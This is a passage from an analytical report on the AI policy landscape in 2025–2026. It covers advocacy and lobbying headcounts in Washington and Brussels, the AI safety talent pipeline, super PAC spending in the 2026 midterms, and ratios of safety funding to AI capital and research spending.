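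The label is a matter of judgement. McAleese puts Encode AI, which campaigns for AI legislation, under governance. His list also leaves out civil rights groups that want binding rules for other reasons. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law lobbied in 2025 for the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, and the NAACP has lobbied on AI and fair housing, according to an analysis by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics (republished by Truthout). The number of people working for stricter rules of some kind is therefore well above 79.

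No similar list seems to exist for groups that want lighter rules. Much of that work is done by staff at companies, trade associations and lobbying firms, who also work on taxes, trade and government contracts. Lobbying records show some of their AI work.

### Lobbyists in Washington and Brussels

US lobbyists must report which issues they work on. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI regulation, searched these reports for its study *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). It found 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 people, or 11%, in 2022. About 90% of the 3,570 mentioned AI itself.

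One lobbyist often has several clients. There are 6,110 pairs of lobbyist and client, and in 5,016 of them (82%) the client is a corporation or trade group. In the other 1,094, the client is a union, university or advocacy group. The table shows some of the largest clients.

| Client | Lobbyists who reported AI issues, 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | 91 |
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
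| Amazon | 48 |
| Google | 45 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 42 |
| Nvidia | 28 |

Any of these people may work on AI only part-time, and lobbying reports do not show how lobbyists divide their time. If the 3,570 spent a tenth of their time on AI, they would amount to 357 full-time equivalents; at a quarter, they would amount to about 890. Either figure would be several times the number of advocates on McAleese's list.

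The rise since 2022 also overstates the amount of new work. OpenSecrets found that military contractors have added the term AI to lobbying they were already doing. Lockheed Martin, for instance, put AI in the same entry as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. But a keyword search misses lobbyists who write "energy infrastructure" when they mean data centres. OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025, while Tanglis and O'Grady, whose search also covered data centres and autonomous vehicles, found more than 1,000.

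The lobbyists in the 5,016 corporate pairings have different aims, and not all of them want lighter rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state-level regulation on the grounds that a patchwork of laws would be hard to comply with. But hospitals, retailers and film companies also lobby on AI, and many of them want protection from AI developers or help using their products. Developers also disagree about chip exports to China, with Nvidia pressing for looser controls and Anthropic arguing for tighter ones.

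The number of organisations hiring AI lobbyists is still growing. More than 100 did so for the first time in early 2026, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The best available figure for Brussels covers all digital policy, not only AI. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, counted 890 full-time technology lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. Of these, 437 had passes to the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups used the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their own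 lobbying.

Unlike the Washington count, this figure measures full-time work, but it also includes lobbying on competition, privacy and online content. In the first half of 2025, technology companies met the European Commission 146 times and members of the Parliament 232 times, often with AI on the agenda. For comparison, McAleese puts the staff of the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, at 50 FTEs.

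### Developers and grantmakers

Olson's 373 safety staff made up about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at their companies. Many of the other employees do not build AI models either. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), OpenAI planned in March 2026 to nearly double its staff to about 8,000 within the year, and the new jobs included sales and helping businesses use its products.

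Research staff make a better comparison. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) gives yearly growth in research and engineering staff of 97% at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. Over three years, those rates would multiply the three workforces by about 8, 16 and 2. McAleese's technical count doubled between 2022 and 2025, which roughly matches DeepMind's rate and is far below the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic started small, though. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770.

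Far fewer people decide where philanthropic money goes. Manifund's estimates for its thirteen funders add up to 140 FTEs, including 75 at Coefficient Giving, 18 at Longview and 12 at Astralis. The OpenAI Foundation, which has the second-largest figure for 2026 giving, has named only three people who work on its AI resilience programme.

Even 140 overstates the number of people who choose grants. Manifund's figure of 75 for Coefficient includes 43 grant staff on teams that focus on AI, plus a share of Coefficient's operations, communications and partnerships staff. One estimate is that there are just 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. But some funders also rely on part-time judges, whom the FTE figures mostly leave out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve in 2026, plus about 40 people who could approve faster grants from their own budgets. Lightcone Commons had fifteen judges.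 If the funders give the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table, each FTE will handle an average of about $13 million, which is one reason staff time can limit giving.

### New people

People usually enter AI safety through research fellowships that last a few months, such as MATS (formerly SERI MATS). According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete such fellowships during the year, three to four times the number of technical FTEs on McAleese's list. Another 15 to 20 programmes prepare people for policy and governance work, and probably graduate several hundred.

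Many of the research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That rate makes places look scarcer than they are, because people apply to several programmes at once. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places. Every programme then accepts 3% of its applicants, but 300 people, or 30%, can get a place somewhere.

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work on AI safety. The share is probably lower at other fellowships, because MATS is unusually prestigious. If 80% of the 2026 fellows sought work in AI safety, 1,600 to 2,000 people would be looking for jobs. The organisations on McAleese's technical list would add only about 130 jobs in a year at his growth rate of 21%.

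Some people complete more than one fellowship, and others find work at AI companies, universities or organisations missing from the list. These cases would have to be very common to explain a gap this large. If they aren't, there are too few jobs for junior researchers.

Employers say they can't find enough experienced people. Junior researchers need supervision, so organisations with few senior researchers hire only juniors who can work without much help. Research managers, heads of operations and people with both technical knowledge and political experience are especially hard to find. Openings for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements.

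Several fellowships also leave places empty despite receiving many applications. Their organisers may be right that the remaining applicants aren't good enough, but they probably turn away some capable people, because they often have little time to read each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Funding another fellowship for beginners would mostly increase the number of people waiting for jobs, while paying experienced people to move into the field or supervise others could create places for them.

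## How much is spent on elections and lobbying over AI?

People with strong views on AI spent heavily on elections as well as lobbying in 2026. Two rival networks of political committees spent about $64 million supporting and opposing candidates for Congress in the 3 November midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules to override state AI laws, spent $37.6 million, and Public First, which wants stricter safeguards, spent $26.4 million.

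These sums are independent expenditures, meaning money spent on advertisements, letters and texts for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement. They are the most reliable figures available, but they leave out a lot of spending. On a broader measure, Public First spent more than its rival.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money reportedly raised or promised | $140M (April) | $80M (September) |
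| Outside money in super PAC filings | About $76M | About $30M |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37.6M | $26.4M |
| All midterm spending | At least $54M (press estimate) | Over $63M (its own count) |
| Cash left in its super PACs | $34M (October) | $1.8M (30 September) |

Most of the filing figures come from the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* by Transformer, a publication on AI politics, and from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The second row excludes transfers between committees in the same network. The cash figures are from before the vote, and Leading the Future kept spending until election day, so it probably finished with somewhat less than $34 million.

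### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC that collects money and passes it to two others: Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October a fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, whose donors are not public.

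Four people supplied about 99% of the money in the filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

Leading the Future reported no new gifts in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

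Brad Carson and Chris Stewart lead Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Anthropic employees are the largest group of named donors. Transformer lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nearly $1 million from the engineer Peter Lofgren and $500,000 from Shauna Kravec.

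Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million. It barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, but many news outlets reported that the money would pay for election advertisements. Neither organization corrected the reports until Transformer asked. The mistake probably helped Public First, because legislators thought a very rich company was ready to defend them.

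The restricted money may still have helped pay for campaigning indirectly. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s campaign work as less than half of its spending. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs. If that counts as campaign work, the group had to spend at least as much on other things, and Anthropic's $20 million could cover most of that other spending.

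Anthropic may also have given more than it announced. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Public First Action had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic, which would be $40 million.

Meta focused on state rather than federal elections, putting $65 million into two committees that support state candidates friendly to the technology industry. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million and a Californian committee received $20 million (AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026)). Congress looked unlikely to pass much technology law, while state legislatures were considering many AI bills (Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025)).

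Very little of Meta's money had been spent by the summer. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, found in June that both of those committees were dormant. Two smaller Meta committees, for races in Texas and Illinois, had spent most or all of the $1.9 million the tracker counted. Adding Meta's $65 million to the other networks' spending would therefore combine mostly unspent money with money already spent.

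### Why the totals differ

The largest gaps between totals probably come from counting pledges. Leading the Future claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, a figure repeated in Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, but in its filing for that year, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million. In April the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PACs have disclosed only about $76 million. The rest may be unpaid pledges or money donors gave to Build American AI, and public filings don't show which.

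Adding up committees' receipts can also count transfers between them twice. Transformer's *Think Big* shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big raised came from Leading the Future, so that money appears in both committees' receipts. Citation Needed gives the network's combined receipts as $80.8 million, which seems to include a $5 million transfer that Leading the Future had already counted. On the other side, the three Public First super PACs raised $34.1 million, but $4.4 million of that was transferred from one to another.

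Nonprofit money is harder to trace. Public First Action supplied about $24 million of the remaining $30 million, so roughly four-fifths of that network's super PAC money has no named original donor. A nonprofit can also run its own ads about candidates, and NOTUS reported that if those ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", the group only has to tell the IRS once a year how much it raised in total.

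This is probably why Public First counts $63 million in midterm spending while its super PACs report $26.4 million. The larger sum may include the nonprofit's advertising, and may also include $3 million that the network gave to another committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was running for Congress. Leading the Future's $54 million probably also includes spending on races outside Congress, since the group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

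### The Bores race

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million supporting him. Together, that is more than a third of the two networks' independent expenditures.

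Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June by 35% to 39%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays CNBC's analysis. With a four-point margin, the attack advertisements could have decided the result, but so could many other things. Bores also had nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him.

But the result changed little for AI policy. No AI group had spent much on Lasher, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Leading the Future spent its $8.2 million to get one fewer vote for AI safety laws, it didn't succeed.

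The network may have wanted to frighten other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, accused it of trying to "intimidate" them, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. On that view, legislators elsewhere would notice that Bores lost and ignore who replaced him.

The attack also hurt its backers by drawing in donors who favour regulation and leading to the protest inside OpenAI that preceded Brockman's withdrawal. The $25 million he kept was three times what Think Big had spent against Bores. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept that the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

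### The November results

By late July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. In November, 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First won.

The industry's worst loss was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. They spent most of it in the last weeks, when her seat began to look unsafe. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. American Mission also backed Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

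Public First could count Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado as successes. Both wrote state AI laws and will soon join the House. It did worse with Republicans. Defending Our Values spent $1.6 million on Florida's 25th district, about half of it against a primary rival of Scott Singer. Singer then lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Think Big had backed.

A newer group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, and both candidates lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

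Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But Democrats won almost everywhere, including in races where AI money played no part, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported. Graham might therefore have lost whatever AI groups had done, and some of Public First's winners would have won anyway.

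### Why win rates prove little

Leading the Future's success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but these figures mostly reflect which candidates each network chose. If a committee backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each had a 40% chance, it could expect about 41 wins out of 48, the same as Leading the Future's record, even if its money had no effect.

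The network did pick many safe candidates. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Trump had endorsed both, and both won more than 50% of the primary vote, which avoided a runoff. Their races "were never close", according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

Both networks also avoided most close races in the autumn. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future considered primaries a better use of money because candidates are less well known then and their views on AI are easier to shape.

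Both sides backed one Republican, Kevin Hern, who was running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Defending Our Values spent $808,341 on him, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Leading the Future backed him when he already led the primary and had Trump's endorsement. One of the networks can count him as a success however he votes on AI. Presumably both wanted a good relationship with someone they expected to become a senator.

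The advertisements say little about AI either. Examples from the two networks in *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) praise one candidate for standing up to drug companies and another for having Trump's support. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that American Mission's advertisement for Gober mentioned technology investment and competition with China but did not mention AI directly. Voters who never heard about a candidate's AI policy could hardly have endorsed it, so these victories are almost no evidence about public support for either side's position.

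### What political money buys

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that, on average, campaign contact did not change whom people voted for in general elections. It did affect votes in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters know less about them. This supports the networks' decision to spend early, although few of the experiments tested television advertising.

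Political donations can also get donors access to senior officials. In an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were political donors. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the other offices. The experiment measured access, not votes. The donors were ordinary contributors, and the effect might be larger for a super PAC with $76 million.

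Some legislators kept their own views after taking the help. Donalds backed state AI regulation that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for "federal guardrails". Grateful legislators might still answer the network's calls, and nobody can yet tell how they will vote.

Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake spent nearly $200 million, part of it to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrencies. Brown lost, and Washington became much friendlier to the industry, according to Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*. In 2026 Fairshake spent another $64 million against him, but he won.

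Fairshake's success may depend on voters not caring much about cryptocurrency. Kyle Morse, also of the Tech Oversight Project, told MarketWatch that most people rarely encounter cryptocurrencies, but they encounter AI every day and worry about its effect on their jobs and electricity bills. Legislators who give in to the AI industry may therefore lose more votes than its money can win back, while giving in to the cryptocurrency industry carries little risk with voters. The Democratic victory makes this hard to prove from one election, but Leading the Future's retreat from close races is consistent with it.

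Money works best for a side that only needs to block a policy change. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that most attempts to change policy failed and that a side's resources had little connection to its success. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

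The network faces the same obstacle, because a federal law that overrides state AI laws would generally need 60 Senate votes. Until one passes, states can continue to legislate, so a deadlock in Congress protects the industry from federal regulation but not from regulation by states such as New York or California.

### Lobbying expenditure

Election spending follows a two-year cycle, while lobbying is continuous. US companies report their total lobbying spending every quarter but do not break it down by issue, so no one can calculate from the reports how much a company spent lobbying on AI.

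Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, much of it on subjects such as privacy and child safety. OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Think Big's spending to defeat Bores exceeded those two companies' combined total.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two groups that count technology lobbyists in Brussels, put the industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, about €10 million. Like the groups' headcount, these figures cover all digital policy, not only AI.

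European companies and trade associations cannot spend on elections as American ones can, so lobbying makes up more of their political activity. In the United States, a company can combine the two. Legislators may listen more to its lobbyists if they know that its investors have $34 million in a super PAC, even if the super PAC never spends it. Neither the lobbying total nor the election total alone is therefore a measure of a company's influence.

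### What each side accuses the other of

Critics accuse the industry of buying deregulation. *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, calls Leading the Future a "corporate supremacist" super PAC. The records support part of this accusation. Nearly all the disclosed money in Leading the Future's network comes from two investors and one executive (with his wife) who stand to profit from AI, and the network openly seeks to override stricter state laws.

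The evidence that Leading the Future's spending has achieved anything is much weaker. The candidate it most opposed lost to a man with the same AI policy, and several candidates it supported want more regulation. The group itself says it wants a single set of national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws.

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, accused American Mission and Think Big of hiding who finally received their money by sending over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies (Birnbaum (2026)). The Intercept put the sum at more than $30 million. This is an allegation, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions. Public First's filings, by contrast, show more about where money went than about who first gave it.

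Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that some critics say Anthropic wants rules that would suit its own business. A company that already spends heavily on safety could bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small competitor. Anthropic's employees are the largest named donors to Public First, but the filings cannot show their motive, because donors who expect AI to be dangerous and donors who want to handicap competitors would support many of the same candidates.

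Philanthropic funding of AI policy work predates the super PACs. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding a network of AI policy staff in Washington. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of fellows working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said that a few wealthy people who feared extreme risks were steering legislators away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias. They also worried that the resulting rules would favour the leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the criticism.

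Such fellowships are legal and common, and industry pays for them too. Politico reported two months later that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had supported AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congressional offices accept fellows because they have few experts and small budgets.

Grant databases show that philanthropists paid for policy staff and research institutes, but not whether a senator would have taken a different position without a particular adviser. A fellow works for the senator, who can ignore the advice, but the people who draft questions and summarise evidence affect which problems the office notices. This influence is cheap compared with elections. If a fellow hypothetically cost $200,000 a year, the $15 million that Jobs and Democracy spent on Bores would have paid for 75 fellows for a year.

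## How does this money compare with what companies and governments spend?

Donors and political committees spend far less than it costs to build AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is almost 400 times the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table of AI safety funders. Other reasonable choices about what to count bring the ratio down to about 17 to 1, although people often cite ratios like the higher one as evidence that safety work is short of money. The ratio is uncertain partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on safety themselves.

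### What developers spend on safety

No AI developer seems to have published an audited figure for its safety spending. Anthropic released detailed accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's three main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably comes under research and development, along with work to make models more capable.

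Staff numbers are the next best evidence. The count of 373 safety staff in Olson's column came from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm she asked to investigate after the companies declined to give figures. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reprints the full column, including the method. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. The firm counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

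OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 "materially understates" its safety staff, because safety work is spread across its teams. It may be right, since a count of full-time safety staff leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. But the companies could settle the question by publishing their figures, and they would benefit from doing so if the true numbers are much higher.

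The count also dates from March. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, nearly half of Glass.ai's estimate for all four companies together.

Headcounts leave out computing power, which is Anthropic's largest expense. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. It does not seem to have published how much computing power the team received, so the promise can't be used to estimate the team's budget.

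Some estimates are little more than guesses. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts OpenAI's safety spending at $200–400 million, or 1–3% of its costs. But according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 shows total costs of $34 billion, so $200–400 million would be only 0.6–1.2%. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the statement, and the Financial Times verified it.

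Another approach is to look at what the companies publish. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and uses an AI model to identify safety research from the titles. A share of publications is weak evidence about budgets, because a company may publish its safety research and keep its most valuable capability research secret. A paper that took two people a month also counts as much as one that took 20 people a year.

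Some safety costs don't appear as spending. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a delay could cost a company more in lost sales than it spends on its safety team's salaries.

### Company money for outside researchers

Companies publish more about the safety research they fund elsewhere, but the amounts are small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up its AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, selected from over 100 proposals. The fund has announced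 no grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $10 million would cover about seven hours of that computing.

Nvidia's pledge is much larger. In October 2026 the company promised British researchers computing valued at $250 million over five years, as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. It is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Three qualifications apply:

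- The pledge is worth $50 million a year, and it provides computing rather than cash, so it can't pay anyone's salary.
- Nvidia put its own value on the gift, which may cost the company less than the price a customer would pay.
- Some of the work may also make AI more capable. Nvidia says that most of the computing will go to the wider safety and security community, but part will support a laboratory at University College London that explores new open-source AI architectures.

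Other commitments are hard to classify. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Someone who worries about jobs would count it as safety money, but someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI probably would not.

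### Government programmes

Governments work on AI safety mainly through institutes that test models and set standards. Britain put £100 million into the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in its 2024 budget for what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Singapore built its institute on a university research centre that it had started with S$50 million. These were opening sums, some for several years, so they indicate the scale of public funding but not the institutes' current spending.

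The European AI Office is mainly a regulator. The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff, well above McAleese's estimate of 50. At an assumed €150,000 each, 125 staff would cost about €19 million a year.

The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, two of the philanthropic funders in Manifund's table. No one has published how much each gave. Anyone who adds up government, company and philanthropic spending could therefore count the same grant three times.

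The US program AI Forge funds university research on how AI models work internally, how to control them and how to make them more reliable. The military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it, with help from CAISI. Its second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. If it made 20 awards, the round would cost about $30 million, which is roughly the difference between the Longview and Macroscopic rows for 2025.

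### What it costs to build AI

The newest plans for capital spending, meaning money for long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips, date from the end of October.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200B | $220B | $220B |
| Google | $175–185B | $195–205B | $195–205B |
| Meta | $115–135B | $130–145B | $135–145B |
| Microsoft | Over $140B (estimate) | $175B | $170B |
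| **Total** | **Over $640B** | **$720–745B** | **$720–740B** |

An often-quoted total of about $725 billion, which dates from after the companies' first-quarter results, is still within the range. The companies have already spent much of this money, unlike the money in most of the philanthropic figures for 2026. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending by the end of September at over $515 billion, around 70% of the year's plan.

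The total leaves out other builders such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

Research spending is harder to find. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or $19.5 billion a year at the same rate. The full-year figure will probably be higher because Anthropic's computing costs have risen. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing of all kinds in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined.

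This report has no comparable figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. OpenAI's $34 billion for 2025 covers all its costs, including serving customers. If all four developers spent on research at Anthropic's first-half rate, their combined total would be about $80 billion a year. That assumption is rough, and the true figure could easily be $50 billion or $120 billion.

### Working out the ratio

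Estimates of how much is spent on AI capabilities for each dollar spent on safety differ widely. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the figure at 100 to 150 dollars, while Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of 200 to 1,200 dollars. Both sources warn that the answer depends on how one counts.

The calculation below uses these inputs:

- Philanthropy is $1.85 billion, Manifund's figure for 2026, which consists largely of forecasts and targets.
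- Government programmes get an allowance of $250 million, which is an assumption.
- The low estimate for company safety work is $400 million. It assumes that each of Glass.ai's 373 people costs about $1 million in pay and computing.
- The high estimate is $2.7 billion. Safety staff were 3.4% of the four developers' employees, and this estimate assumes that they also account for 3.4% of the $80 billion in research spending.

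| Safety spending counted | Amount | Ratio to all capital spending ($730B) | Ratio to developers' research ($80B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy alone | $1.85B | 395 to 1 | 43 to 1 |
| Philanthropy, governments and companies (low) | $2.5B | 292 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Philanthropy, governments and companies (high) | $4.8B | 152 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

The highest ratio is more than 20 times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from the choice between capital and research spending, which changes the ratio by a factor of nine. Adding companies and governments to philanthropy changes it by a factor of 2.6 at most. Uncertainty about government budgets matters little, because if the allowance doubled to $500 million, the ratio of 32 would fall only to 29.

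The philanthropic forecast affects the ratios more. If donors give only $1.48 billion, the total after discounting the least certain rows of Manifund's table, the ratios in the first row rise to 493 and 54. Separately, if developers spend $50 billion on research instead of $80 billion, the ratio of that spending to philanthropy alone is 27 to 1.

### Why data centres are a poor comparison

Capital spending pays for much more than AI research. The four companies use their data centres to run search engines, social networks, online shops and cloud services for other businesses. They also use them to answer customers' questions with existing models, which does not make the next model more capable. Total capital spending is therefore a poor comparison for safety research grants.

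According to its accounts, Anthropic used $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal use, equal to about 2% of the roughly $305 billion that the four companies invested in the same six months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic mostly rents its computing, while the four companies are buying equipment that they will use for years. A chip that costs $50,000 and lasts five years provides about $10,000 worth of computing a year. Capital spending counts the whole price at once, whereas a one-year grant pays only for work done within the year.

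Adding the developers' budgets to capital spending would count much of the same computing twice. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, and Microsoft spends on data centres partly to earn that money.

There is still a case for including some of the capital spending. Companies can move chips between training and serving customers, and Anthropic, quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Revenue from customers also pays for further research. Some risks, such as fraud or lost jobs, depend on how widely people use AI. A donor who worries about those risks has a reason to count the data centres that serve customers, but should then also count spending on fraud prevention and retraining workers as safety money.

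Research spending is hard to classify because the same work can serve both purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Depending on how one divides such work, either side of the ratio could be billions of dollars larger.

### What the ratio can tell a donor

The four largest spenders invest about $2 billion a day, more than the total philanthropy in Manifund's table for all of 2026. The four developers could match that philanthropy with about 2% of their assumed research spending. A modest change in company policy could therefore add more money than all but the very largest donors. That is a reason to value grants that might bring about such a change.

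A donor can learn much less from the ratio about what another dollar would achieve. In October Microsoft cut its planned investment by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity. With philanthropy at $1.85 billion, that cut lowered the ratio by almost three points but led to no additional safety research. Similarly, a new data centre for storing photographs would raise the ratio without making a grant to an AI safety laboratory more valuable.

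More spending on AI sometimes creates more work for safety researchers. If an independent laboratory tests every major model before release, and developers start releasing twice as many, the laboratory has to hire more staff or test less thoroughly. The number of models waiting for tests would be a better guide to its needs than the amount companies invest.

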